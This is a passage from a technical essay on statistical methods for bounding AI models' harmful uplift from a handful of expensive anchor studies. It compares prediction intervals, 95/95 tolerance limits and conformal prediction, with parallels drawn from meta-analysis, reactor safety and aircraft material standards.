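With three studies, the interval almost always contains its target because t with one degree of freedom is 12.7, which makes the interval very wide. When real differences between studies are much larger than the noise, five studies are enough for accurate coverage. Accurate coverage is harder to achieve when the two are similar in size. As studies are added, t falls quickly, but the estimate of τ² is still often zero or far too low.

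The example is one of the difficult cases because it has six anchors and a ratio of 7/9, or 0.78. The nearest entries in the table show coverage of 89% to 95%. These are two-sided intervals, so only about half of the misses are above the upper end. With seven studies and a ratio of 1, such misses occur in about 5.5% of cases, more than twice the intended 2.5%.

Coverage is usually worse when the studies differ in size. When Partlett and Riley made one of seven studies ten times larger than the rest, coverage fell to 87% at a ratio of 1 and 85% at a ratio of 0.5. Anchor studies of AI models could easily differ as much, since Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten. Partlett and Riley also tried fewer degrees of freedom and several other estimates of the standard error, but none consistently corrected the coverage.

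Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, attribute the problem to treating a single estimate of τ² as the true value. They ran three sets of simulations with 25,000 repetitions per setting. In the first set, with 3 to 25 studies, the interval of Higgins and colleagues covered the new effect about 90% of the time. Their method replaces the single estimate with thousands of values of τ² compatible with the observed spread. Its coverage was close to 95% in almost every setting, and the lowest figure in the first set was 93.6%, with three studies and very small real differences between them. In three published meta-analyses, the new intervals were 11% to 31% wider than those of Higgins and colleagues.

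A related weakness affects models that do have an anchor study. An evaluator can combine that study's result with evidence from the other studies to estimate the model's true uplift more precisely. In *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, van Aert, Schmid and colleagues (2021) found, in simulations for medical studies, that intervals built this way contain the true effect far too rarely when the real differences between studies are small but not negligible.

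### Carrying the uncertainty through

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) describes a newer method whose steps are easier to follow. The method draws a plausible value of τ², then a plausible average given that value, and then a new true effect given both. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the limits from the percentiles of the simulated effects. In simulations with 4 to 20 studies, its coverage was generally at or above that of the method by Nagashima and colleagues, and its intervals were slightly wider. With few studies and small real differences, its coverage was sometimes a little above 95%.

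An evaluator can adapt the procedure to a fitted line. In the example, the squared errors add up to 64. Dividing 64 by a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a plausible total variance. Subtracting 9 for study noise leaves the real variance, or zero if the result is negative. The evaluator then draws a height for the line at a score of 60 and a distance from the line for the new model. The 95th percentile of the simulated true uplifts is about 36.0.

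This is higher than the 34.8 from the single estimate, because some of the plausible variances are much larger than 16. It is lower than the 37.2 for a study's result, because it leaves out the noise of a new study. The model passes under all three calculations, so in this example the choice between them affects only the margin.

Noma and Schwarzer also analyzed six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, too few to estimate precisely how much the true effects differ. The average risk ratio was 0.82, where values below 1 mean benefit, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 0.94. The estimate of τ² was only 0.001, but its confidence interval reached 0.285, enough for true risk ratios to differ from the average by a typical factor of 1.7. The upper limit of the prediction interval was 1.14 with the method of Higgins and colleagues and 1.20 with the new method. The treatment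 therefore works on average, but the trials do not rule out harm in a new setting.

Such reversals are common. Mátrai and colleagues cite *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016), which re-evaluated 479 meta-analyses with statistically significant average effects. In 72% of them, the 95% prediction interval included the possibility of no effect, and in 20% it included an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. Mátrai and colleagues attribute this partly to small samples. The meta-analyses had a median of four studies, and with so few, most prediction intervals are wider than the true spread of effects. Part of the 72% may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than treatments that fail in some places.

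Statisticians disagree about how many studies a prediction interval needs. Nagashima and colleagues consider their method sound with three. Partlett and Riley accept five for the standard interval if the studies are of similar size and the real differences between them exceed the noise. Mátrai and colleagues advise against reporting any prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, and ask for at least 30 when real differences make up less than half of the total variance, as they do in the example (44%).

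The disagreement is mostly about the standard an interval must meet. Nagashima and colleagues want the average coverage to be right, which a good method can achieve with very few studies, while Mátrai and colleagues want a reader to be able to trust the single interval in a published paper. A developer who bases a release decision on one bound from one set of anchors is in that reader's position. Six anchors can therefore support a prediction limit with the right average coverage, but they give little assurance that the one limit the developer calculates is high enough.

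### Errors that are not normal

All these calculations assume that models' distances from the line are normally distributed. Adding anchors makes this assumption less important for the limit for the mean, which depends on an average of many errors, but not for the prediction limit, which must also cover the new model's own distance from the line.

Mátrai and colleagues tested several other shapes for the distribution of true effects. When the distribution was skewed or had two peaks, average coverage was very similar to the normal case. This is only partly reassuring because they tested two-sided intervals, in which too many misses on one side can offset too few on the other. Suppose that models' distances from the line followed a shifted exponential distribution, with most models slightly below the line and a few far above it. Even if the evaluator knew the line and the scatter exactly,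 the usual one-sided 95% limit would fail 7.1% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval would cover 94.8% of models, but every miss would be a model above the upper end. A simulation of two-sided intervals could therefore fail to reveal the error that matters for an inability claim.

A bound can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution. Higgins and colleagues cite Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at least 95% of true effects lie within 4.47 standard deviations of their average, whatever the shape. They call the resulting intervals impractically wide. The one-sided version needs 4.36 standard deviations. In the example, this would put the limit at 27.5 + 4.36 × 4.55 = 47.3 even if s were exactly right, and the model would fail. Methods that use the ranks of past errors also avoid assuming a shape, but they need more than six anchors to give a 95% bound.

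### Scatter that grows with the score

The formula also uses the same s at every score. The equivalent assumption in meta-analysis is that τ² is the same for every study, which Higgins and colleagues call a strong assumption. It may not hold for AI models, because capable models can differ much more in how well they help with a task than models that know almost nothing about it. Noise in the anchor studies would add little to this effect. If 20% of people succeed without a model, the noise in a pass-or-fail trial is about 7% greater when the uplift is 32.5 points than when it is 7.5.

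Suppose the true scatter is proportional to the score and the six anchors still give a pooled s of 4. The scatter would then be about 1.7 points at a score of 20 and 5 points at a score of 60. The line would also be less certain at 60, because the high-scoring anchors influence its height there the most and would have the largest errors. Together these changes raise the limit from 37.2 to about 39.9. The model would pass by a tenth of a point, and even that overstates the margin, because uneven scatter also makes s less reliable than four degrees of freedom imply.

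If scatter grows in proportion to the outcome, the usual remedy is to fit the line to the logarithm of the outcome, as Ho and colleagues did with time horizons. This works only for positive quantities, and an uplift measured as a difference in success rates can be zero or negative, as it was in Hong and colleagues' trial. The evaluator would then have to express the uplift as a ratio or model the growth in scatter directly. Either way, the evaluator would need a reason from outside the data, because six errors are too few to show whether the scatter grows.

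## The view that the bound must cover nearly every model the rule will clear

A tolerance limit has two percentages, the share of models it should cover and the confidence that it covers at least that share. A 95/95 limit for models that score 60 should lie above the outcomes of at least 95% of those models, and the method for calculating it should achieve this for 95% of the sets of anchors that could have arisen. A prediction limit has only one percentage, which averages over chance variation in both the anchors and the new model.

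The two are separated because developers are likely to reuse the same anchors many times. A developer would fit the line once, choose a rule for clearing models and apply that same rule to each new release, so an unlucky set of anchors would distort every decision.

In the example, about one set of anchors in 15 would give a prediction limit so low that more than 20% of models with a score of 60 exceed it. If a developer used such a set to clear twenty models with that score, and the limit was just below the harm threshold, we would expect at least four of them to be above the threshold. Because anchor studies are so expensive, several developers might share the same published anchors, and an unlucky set would then give all of them a limit that is too low.

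### Calibrating once and measuring many times

Laboratories have long faced the same problem. Scheffe (1973), in *A Statistical Theory of Calibration*, considered two related quantities, one easy to measure and one difficult. A laboratory measures both on a limited number of items, then uses the relation between them to interpret a very large number of easy measurements. Police, for example, use a breathalyzer reading to infer the alcohol in a driver's blood. Han, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical calibration and exact one-sided simultaneous tolerance intervals for polynomial regression*, describe the guarantee that most of this literature aims for, which is that, with a stated level of confidence, the calibration experiment should lead to at least a stated share of all later inferences being correct.

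AI evaluation differs from this setting in two ways. First, Scheffe assumed that the difficult measurement has negligible error compared with the easy one, but anchor studies are very noisy. Second, a laboratory can choose the true values, such as by exposing detectors to known levels of radon. It then fits the reading as a function of the true level and uses the line in reverse to estimate the level from a new reading. An evaluator cannot build a model with a chosen uplift, so the example fits uplift as a function of the score.

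### Deriving the limit

Let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean that covers the chosen share of a normal distribution, which is 1.645 for 95%. If σ is the true scatter, 95% of models with a given score have outcomes below the true line plus zσ. The tolerance limit has the form estimate + k × s, and k must be large enough that

estimate + k × s ≥ true line + z × σ

for 95% of the possible sets of anchors. Subtracting the estimate from both sides and dividing by s√h turns this into

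(Z + z/√h) ÷ (s/σ) ≤ k/√h.

Here h is the same as in the earlier limits, and Z is the error in the height of the fitted line, measured in standard errors. If the models' errors are normal, Z has a standard normal distribution.

The left side follows what statisticians call a noncentral t distribution. An ordinary t distribution comes from dividing a standard normal error by s/σ, the estimated scatter relative to the true one. The noncentral version adds a constant, the noncentrality, to the error before the division. In this case the constant is z/√h, the distance from the true line to the outcome that the limit must exceed, in standard errors of the line. Because the number being divided is already large, an s that is too small makes the result very large, which gives the distribution a long upper tail. If t′ is its 95% point with n − 2 degrees of freedom, then

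k = √h × t′.

*On the Exact Two-Sided Tolerance Intervals for Univariate Normal Distribution* (Witkovský, 2014) gives this factor for a single sample and shows that fitting a regression line changes only h and the degrees of freedom. According to the R documentation, the function *regtol.int* calculates one-sided tolerance bounds for a regression. The exact distribution matters when there are few anchors, because a common approximation makes k too small, especially for samples below 50.

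For the model with a score of 60, √h is 0.543, the estimate is 27.5 and s is 4. The following limits all have 95% confidence.

| Share of models covered | Noncentrality | t′ | k | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.13 | 1.16 | 32.1 |
| 90% | 2.36 | 6.54 | 3.55 | 41.7 |
| 95% | 3.03 | 7.97 | 4.33 | 44.8 |
| 99% | 4.28 | 10.75 | 5.84 | 50.9 |

The limit for a share of 50% is the same as the confidence limit for the mean, because half of all models lie below the true line, so z is zero and the noncentral t distribution becomes the ordinary t distribution. An evaluator who uses the limit for the mean therefore claims, with 95% confidence, that at least half of the models with this score are below the limit.

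The harm threshold is 40, so the model fails if the limit has to cover 90% of models or more. It passed with the prediction limit of 37.2, which covers 95% of models with only 73% confidence. The two verdicts are compatible because the anchors make it unlikely that this model exceeds the threshold, but do not show with 95% confidence that a rule clearing all models with this score would be correct for 95% of them.

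Like the prediction limit, these limits apply to the results of anchor studies, not to true uplift. *Upper Tolerance Intervals Adjusted for Multiple Nuisance Uncertainties* (2008) addresses a similar problem in manufacturing, where measured variation includes uncertainty from sources other than the product. If 3 points of the scatter in the example are study noise, simulating plausible values of the real variance, as for the prediction limit, lowers the 95/95 limit to about 44 and the 90/95 limit to about 41, but the model still fails both.

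### How engineers use tolerance limits

Nuclear engineers use 95/95 limits to check that a reactor would stay within its safety limits in an accident. One of those safety limits is the US cap of 2200°F (about 1,200°C) on the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The rules originally required specific conservative assumptions in the calculation to account for uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item C-4* describes a project in which the agency's staff developed a statistical assessment of how certain that temperature limit was.

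Engineers cannot stage the accident many times, so they run a computer model of it with different plausible inputs. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains that the model stands in for the real reactor and that the statistical bound meets regulators' expectation of a high probability of staying within the limits. In an analysis of a mild accident, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) ran 59 cases and took the highest cladding temperature as the 95/95 limit. This method does not assume any shape for the distribution. Fifty-nine is also the number of clean trials needed for a 5% limit on a success rate, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

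The "share" here is a share of the possible courses of one accident, not of a population of reactors. Additional runs also take only computing time and labor, so 59 runs are practical, whereas no AI developer could afford 59 anchor studies.

Strength limits for aircraft materials are a closer parallel because they have to hold for material that nobody has tested. They are lower bounds, since the danger is a part that is too weak. *A User's Guide to RECIPE* (Vangel, 1994), a manual for a program that calculates these limits, defines the two standard ones. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than the A-basis value and at least 90% stronger than the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence.

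Vangel explains why the industry adopted these definitions. The older method divides a stress at which the material often fails by a safety factor. This treats strength as a known constant, although many materials vary considerably, and it can make structures heavier than necessary, which is a serious drawback in aircraft. A tolerance limit bases the margin on the measured variation, so a consistent material gets a smaller margin than an inconsistent one.

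US law determines which value applies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964) requires 99% with 95% confidence where the failure of a single part would destroy a component's structural integrity, and 90% with 95% confidence where other parts would safely take over the load. The FAA's *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) adopted changes the agency had developed with European authorities and the aviation industry.

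By analogy, the share an inability claim has to cover would depend on what else prevents the harm. If a developer has other safeguards that would stop most misuse, a wrong inability claim is like the failure of one part among several. But developers often make inability claims in order to do without safeguards. Nothing else would then prevent the harm if the claim were wrong, so the stricter requirement would apply, and the limit in the example would be 50.9.

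These values are based on far more tests than there are anchors in any set. Rubadue's *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (2015) lists the requirements for the handbook of metal strengths that US aerospace companies rely on. An A-basis or B-basis value for the main tensile properties needs at least 100 tests, from ten heats (batches of molten metal) and ten production lots. An A-basis value that assumes no shape for the distribution needs 299 tests. Rubadue says that the strengths are not normally distributed, and that it takes about 100 tests to determine how skewed they are. Six anchors are too few to determine whether models' distances from the line are skewed.

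The requirement for ten heats and ten lots also matters for AI. Specimens from the same batch tend to resemble one another, so a hundred specimens from one batch provide less information than a hundred from many batches. Vangel warns that an engineer who pools several batches and ignores the differences between them will underestimate the variation and may set the design strength too high. When the data come from only one batch, the program prints a warning that it has assumed the differences between batches are negligible. Wichita State University's (2025) report on a composite material has a separate section for estimates from only one or two batches.

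Models from the same developer may resemble one another because they share training data and methods. If all six anchors came from one developer, they could lie close to the line while another developer's models lay well above it. At best, the tolerance limit would then cover 95% of the first developer's models, and the problem would not be visible in the formula.

### Bounds that hold at every score at once

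The limit of 44.8 has 95% confidence for models with a score of 60. If a developer also calculates limits for scores of 40, 50 and 70 from the same anchors, the chance that at least one of the four is too low is more than 5%. A simultaneous bound limits the chance of being too low at one or more scores in a range to 5%.

Working and Hotelling solved this problem for the average line in 1929. Their band replaces the multiplier t with √(2F), where F is the 95% point of an F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. With six anchors, this raises the multiplier of a two-sided 95% interval from 2.78 to 3.73. The band then contains the true line at every score with 95% confidence, however many scores the evaluator looks at, but it does not cover individual models, which scatter around that line.

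Han and colleagues trace simultaneous tolerance limits, which do, to a 1963 paper by Lieberman and Miller. The early methods gave wider limits than necessary. Chvosteková (2011), in *A comparison of simultaneous tolerance intervals in a simple linear regression model*, tested five of them on 10,000 simulated samples of 19 points each. When the intended confidence was 95%, the actual confidence was between 98.1% and 99.5%. In 1991, Mee, Eberhardt and Reeve published narrower two-sided limits, which have to hold only over a restricted range of scores. Odeh and Mee had published a one-sided version the year before, with the form

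upper limit = estimate + λ × s × (z + 2√h).

The same multiplier λ applies at every score in the range. To find it, Han and colleagues simulate a million data sets and take the λ that is large enough for the required share of them. They extended the method to fitted curves and to any range of scores. In the example, λ is about 1.84 for scores from 20 to 70, and the limit at a score of 60 rises from 44.8 to about 48.

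Statisticians disagree about whether this extra width is necessary when one calibration is used for many later measurements. Witkovský reports that Mee and Eberhardt recommended the limits for single scores because they considered the simultaneous ones too conservative in practice. Han and colleagues say they have constructed cases in which limits for single scores do not give the intended guarantee.

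For an inability claim with one fixed threshold, however, the limit for single scores should be enough. Suppose that harm rises with the score, and define the true boundary as the highest score at which at least 95% of models are truly below the threshold. The rule sets its cut-off where the calculated limit reaches the threshold, and it makes an error only if that cut-off is above the true boundary. If the calculated limit also rises with the score, this can happen only when the limit at the true boundary is too low. The boundary is unknown, but it is a single score, so the chance of this error is at most 5%. A developer would need a simultaneous bound to publish a separate numerical limit for every model, or to apply several thresholds to the same fitted line.

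### Whether so wide a limit is useful

Critics can object that with so few anchors, a tolerance limit rejects models that are almost certainly safe. Suppose the fitted line in the example is exactly right and the true scatter is 4 points. More than 99.9% of models with a score of 60 would then be below the threshold. If the developer collected a new set of six anchors, the 95/95 limit would clear such a model only 29% of the time, compared with 81% for the prediction limit. For a developer with one model to judge, the 95/95 limit is also stricter than its name suggests, because the model has on average about a 1% chance of exceeding it.

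The rule is also stricter than it needs to be for most of the models it clears. The 95% guarantee applies to models at the cut-off, and models with lower scores are usually further below the threshold. The overall share of wrongly cleared models would therefore normally be well under 5%.

Defenders of the limit can reply that its width reflects how little the developer knows. The limit is 17.3 points above the estimate. Even with unlimited anchors, 6.6 of those points would remain, because models with the same score differ. The other 10.7 points come from having only six anchors, and mostly from the resulting uncertainty about the scatter. If the developer knew that the scatter was exactly 4 points, the 95/95 limit would be 37.7 and the model would pass.

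The anchors are consistent with a much larger scatter, up to a one-sided 95% limit of 9.5 points. With a scatter that large, 5% of models with a score of 60 would have outcomes above 43.1, even if the line were exactly right. A developer who clears these models under a fixed rule is therefore assuming that the true scatter is close to the estimate.

This reply is persuasive if the anchors are the developer's only evidence about the scatter. But engineers have the same difficulty, and they reduce it by using other data. Vangel notes that an engineer may have only five measurements under given conditions, and that using these alone often gives "prohibitively low" values. If the material varies by the same amount under other conditions, the engineer can combine all the data in one regression, which gives a much better estimate of the variation.

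Witkovský calculated that, for ten measurements from one group, the factor k for a two-sided interval that covers 99% of the group with 95% confidence is 4.44. If three other groups of ten have the same true variation, pooling the four estimates of that variation lowers k for the first group to 3.39.

An AI developer could do something similar with anchor studies that measure several outcomes for the same models. If the scatter around the line were the same for each outcome, the developer could pool the estimates, but would have to defend that assumption. The outcomes also would not be independent. A model that explains itself unusually well to beginners would probably be above the line for all of them, so four outcomes would provide less information than four separate sets of models.

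Having few measurements also matters less when the scatter is small compared with the distance to the threshold. One of Vangel's examples has five strength measurements, which leave four degrees of freedom, the same number as the six anchors leave. The measurements average 339, and the lowest is 328. Because they vary so little, the B-basis value calculated from them is 311, only 8% below the average. An engineer could use that value if other batches are similar. In the AI example, k is about the same size, but the distance from the estimate to the threshold is only about three times the scatter.

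A developer who cannot meet the 95/95 standard can still make a weaker claim. The six anchors show with 95% confidence that at least 86% of models that score 60 are below the threshold. A regulator can judge whether that share is acceptable, which is harder when a developer reports only that the model passed.

The developer can also measure the model itself. The federal rule on aircraft materials allows a higher design strength if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before use and confirms that the item is strong enough. The equivalent for AI is an anchor study of the model itself, so that the claim no longer depends on what other models with the same score can do. Unlike a strength test, that study would have considerable noise, so its result would need an upper bound too.

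## The view that the bound should not assume a shape for the errors

The prediction limit of 37.2 and the 95/95 tolerance limit of 44.8 both assume that models' distances from the line are normally distributed, and six anchors are too few to test this. Conformal prediction assumes no particular distribution and sets the bound from the ranks of errors that the evaluator has already observed. It still requires the new model to be exchangeable with the anchors, meaning that the new model could equally well have been any one of them. A new frontier model may not meet this requirement, because it is often more capable than all the anchors.

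### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest version uses some anchors to fit the line and the others to measure how wrong the line is. To get an upper bound with an accepted chance of error α, the evaluator does the following:

1. Divide the anchors at random into two groups and fit the line to the first group only.
2. For each of the n anchors in the second group, the calibration anchors, subtract the line's estimate from the measured outcome. Keep the sign, because only models above the line threaten the claim.
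3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error of rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and add it to the new model's estimate.

The proof that this works is a counting argument. The new model also has an error, though it is unmeasured. Because the evaluator fixed the line without using the new model or the calibration anchors, all n + 1 errors are exchangeable. If no two are equal, the new model's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It is below the k-th smallest calibration error exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 errors, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), this probability is at least 1 − α, and ties between errors can only raise it.

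The argument would fail if the evaluator had also fitted the line to the calibration anchors. Least squares pulls the line towards the points it is fitted to, so the anchors' errors would tend to be smaller than the new model's.

### The price in anchors

With n calibration anchors, the largest available rank is n, so a finite bound can guarantee at most n/(n + 1) coverage. If the formula gives a rank above n, the bound is infinite. A finite 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 calibration anchors, since 19/20 is 95%.

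Suppose the evaluator had fixed the example's line in advance from other data, so that all six anchors could be used for calibration. The sorted errors are −4, −4, 0, 0, 4 and 4. Adding the largest to the estimate gives a bound of 27.5 + 4 = 31.5, with a guaranteed coverage of 6/7, or 85.7%. For 95% coverage, the bound requires the error of rank ⌈0.95 × 7⌉ = 7. There are only six errors, so the bound is infinite and the model fails however high the threshold is.

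In fact the line comes from the same six anchors, so the evaluator would have to split them into one group to fit the line and another to measure its errors. If the anchors with scores of 20, 40 and 60 determined the line, the new model's estimate would be 29.5, the largest error among the other three would be 5, and the bound would be 34.5. If the two groups were swapped, the estimate would be 26.5 and the bound 31.5. The arbitrary choice of split therefore changes the bound by 3 points, and the guaranteed coverage is only 75% either way.

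### Avoiding the split

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, describe a method that uses every anchor for both purposes. The evaluator leaves out one anchor, refits the line to the rest, and uses that line twice: to find the error for the omitted anchor and to estimate the new model's outcome. Adding the two gives a sum. After doing this for every anchor, the evaluator takes the sum of rank k as the bound. In the one-sided version, with signed errors, the example gives:

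| Score of omitted anchor | Its error | Estimate for the new model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 30 | +5.7 | 27.3 | 33.0 |
| 40 | −4.9 | 28.1 | 23.2 |
| 50 | −4.9 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| 60 | +5.7 | 25.8 | 31.5 |
| 70 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The bound is the largest sum, 33.0. The errors are larger than the 4 points in the original fit because each line is fitted without the anchor it predicts.

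The older jackknife adds the same errors to the estimate from the full line, which gives 33.2 here. The difference is small, but the older method has no general guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that this is because the full line is fitted to one more anchor than the lines that produced the errors, so the new model's error is not quite comparable with them. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which the older jackknife never covers the new outcome.

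Jackknife+ avoids splitting the anchors, but its general guarantee is weaker. An evaluator who aims for coverage of 1 − α is guaranteed only 1 − 2α, so a target of 95% gives a guarantee of 90%. Barber and colleagues show that removing the factor of two requires further assumptions. They expect coverage to be close to the target in practice, and the worst cases they construct are deliberately artificial.

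With few anchors, this loss of coverage disappears. When the bound is the largest of the n sums, the new model can exceed it only if it has the higher error in n comparisons, one with each anchor. Each comparison leaves out the new model and one anchor, fits the line to the rest, and checks which of the two has the higher error. At most one of the n + 1 models can have the higher error in all its comparisons, and each is equally likely to be that one, so the new model exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/(n + 1). The bound of 33.0 therefore has a guaranteed coverage of 6/7, rather than the 5/7 that the general theorem gives. Likewise, 19 anchors can guarantee 95% coverage without a split.

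Full conformal prediction also keeps every anchor, and it guarantees a coverage of 1 − α at every rank. The evaluator picks a possible value for the new model's outcome, adds the model to the anchors with that value, and refits the line. The value stays in the range unless the new model's error ranks too high. Barber and colleagues consider this too slow for most applications because the evaluator has to refit the line for every possible value, but they list linear regression among the exceptions. In the example, the new model's error becomes the largest of the seven once its outcome passes 32.5, so the bound is 32.5, again with a coverage of 6/7.

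At 86% coverage, a prediction limit that assumes normal errors would be 33.1, close to the limit that assumes no shape. Raising the coverage to 95% increases the normal limit to 37.2. That increase rests on the assumption of normality, because the six anchors contain no information about how often errors that large occur.

Critics can reply that the conformal bound discards too much information. Once the threshold is above the largest sum, raising it further does not increase the guaranteed confidence. With six anchors, the guarantee is 86% whether the threshold is 34 or 90, although a model with an estimate of 27.5 is plainly less likely to reach 90. Any statement about that difference requires an assumption about how quickly large errors become rare. The normal distribution is one such assumption, and a developer who relies on it should say that the last few percentage points of confidence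 come from that assumption.

### Average coverage and coverage from these anchors

Like the prediction limit's 95%, the conformal guarantee is an average over all possible sets of anchors. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes it as a guarantee for a predictor before it is calibrated. Once the evaluator has chosen the calibration anchors, the true coverage is fixed but unknown. Across possible sets, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, a result the paper credits to Vovk (2012).

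A bound that uses the largest calibration error covers less than 95% of models only if all n calibration errors are below the 95th percentile of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 19 anchors, this probability is 38%, so a conformal bound with an average coverage of 95% has only a 62% chance of covering at least 95% of models. With six anchors and a line fixed in advance, the chance of covering at least 95% of models is 26%.

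By the same formula, raising it to 95% takes 59 anchors. The largest of their errors then gives the distribution-free 95/95 tolerance limit, named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, which Idaho National Laboratory used for its reactor calculations. The following counts are for calibration alone:

| Share of models to cover | Anchors needed on average | Anchors needed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
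| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

At two trials a year with one model in each, 19 anchors would take nine and a half years, and 59 would take almost thirty. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as the largest biology trial did, 19 anchors would cost about $36 million.

Two papers from December 2025 criticize how people use conformal prediction with small calibration sets. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize nine types of tissue in images of the colon and calibrated it repeatedly on different small sets, with a target coverage of 90%. With 10 images per set, true coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution implies. With 200 images per set, it never fell below 85%.

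Kladny and colleagues object that the standard guarantee assumes a hospital recalibrates with fresh data before each use, whereas a real hospital calibrates once and then treats many patients. They add that guarantees for a single calibration set exist but become informative only when the set is large. A developer who uses the same anchors to clear several models is in the same position as the real hospital.

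Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, study fast approximations to compute-intensive engineering simulations, a problem much like inferring an anchor study's result from a cheap score. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, nearly half of the calibrations cover less than 90% of new cases, and about one in ten covers less than 86%. They propose using the lowest rank that, according to the Beta distribution, achieves a minimum coverage with a confidence that the user chooses. For a minimum of 90% with 95% confidence, the rank among 100 errors rises from 91 to 96.

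This turns the conformal bound into a distribution-free tolerance limit. The interval becomes wider, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest narrowing it, if necessary, by accepting a lower minimum coverage or less confidence. With six anchors, even using the largest error as the bound gives a minimum coverage of only 61% with 95% confidence. A developer could report that figure honestly, but few regulators would accept it as support for an inability claim.

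Evaluators have cheap scores for many models without anchor studies, and this extra information might help. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, weight the calibration cases unequally so that their weighted average on some quantity matches its average in a larger group. For AI models, that quantity could be the cheap score. In large samples, this can make coverage vary less from one calibration set to another. But because the weights depend on the data, the rank argument no longer applies, and coverage is guaranteed only up to a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. One part of that margin, √(π/(2n)), is 51 percentage points by itself for six anchors.

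### What the coverage refers to

The guarantee also averages over new models with all kinds of scores on the cheap evaluation. If capable models scatter more around the line, a bound with the same allowance at every score can cover nearly all weak models and too few strong ones, and still have the promised overall coverage. The usual remedy, group-balanced conformal prediction, calibrates separately in each range of scores. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues point out that this makes calibration sets small even when the whole data set is large. A 95% bound for strong models alone would need 19 strong anchors.

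Like the earlier limits, a conformal bound applies to the measured result of a new anchor study. The true uplift will usually exceed the bound less often than the measured result does, but this is not guaranteed without assumptions about the shape of the errors. If the noise is independent and as likely to raise a result as to lower it, then whenever the true uplift is above the bound, the measured result is above it at least half the time. The true uplift therefore exceeds the bound at most twice as often as the measured result does. In the worst case, a 95% bound on the measured result is a 90% bound on the true uplift.

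### Borrowing errors from other outcomes

An evaluator with too few errors for one outcome could use errors from other outcomes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, do this for public benchmarks. They collected 2,604 scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation in scores. Their method, BenchPress, uses this pattern to predict missing scores, with a median error of 4.6 points.

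To see how the uncertainty depends on the number of known scores, they took the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each. For each benchmark they hid 10 scores, revealed 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the others, and predicted the hidden ones. They then built 80% conformal intervals for each benchmark, setting the width from the errors on the other 22. Even for a benchmark with only five known scores, the width could therefore be based on about 220 errors.

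| Known scores on the benchmark | Median error (points) | Coverage of the 80% interval | Median width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 79.9% | 32.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 79.8% | 25.3 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 80.0% | 23.3 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 79.8% | 23.0 |

The coverage is almost exactly right, even with five known scores, but it is an average over the 23 benchmarks, so the intervals could be too narrow for some benchmarks and too wide for others. The width falls by 7 points between 5 and 10 known scores and by only 0.3 between 15 and 20. Most of the remaining width therefore comes from models that depart from the common pattern, and more scores on the same benchmark would not remove it.

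Another of their calculations supports the case against assuming normal errors. They adjusted each interval to the estimated reliability of the prediction, and the typical width was 19.6 points for 80% coverage and 35.4 for 95%. If the adjusted errors were normal, the 95% interval would be only about 30 points wide, so large errors were more common than a normal distribution fitted to the moderate errors would suggest. Benchmark scores don't measure harm, but they are the nearest outcome for which so many prediction errors are available.

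Errors in predicting other outcomes could be used in the same way for an expensive outcome only if they resembled the errors in predicting it, at least after rescaling. The natural candidates are other expensive outcomes, such as several laboratory tasks from the same trials. There are few of these, and, as with pooled estimates of the scatter, their errors would not be independent.

The number of outcomes also matters more than the number of errors. One outcome may be much harder to predict than the rest, so a hundred errors on one outcome show little about how large the errors on another could be. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) covers grouped data like this, and its version of jackknife+ leaves out a whole group at a time. A 95% bound for an outcome whose own errors have not been measured would need at least 19 other outcomes, all exchangeable with it, by the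 rank argument.

Errors on public benchmarks are plentiful, but there are two reasons to doubt that they resemble errors on harm outcomes. First, an uplift study measures people as well as a model, which adds noise that benchmarks lack. Second, predictions in the study by Zeng and Papailiopoulos were better when another benchmark closely tracked the target, and safety benchmarks may lack such a match. Across the 132 benchmarks they could compare, the median correlation with the closest other benchmark was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.62, for a safety suite.

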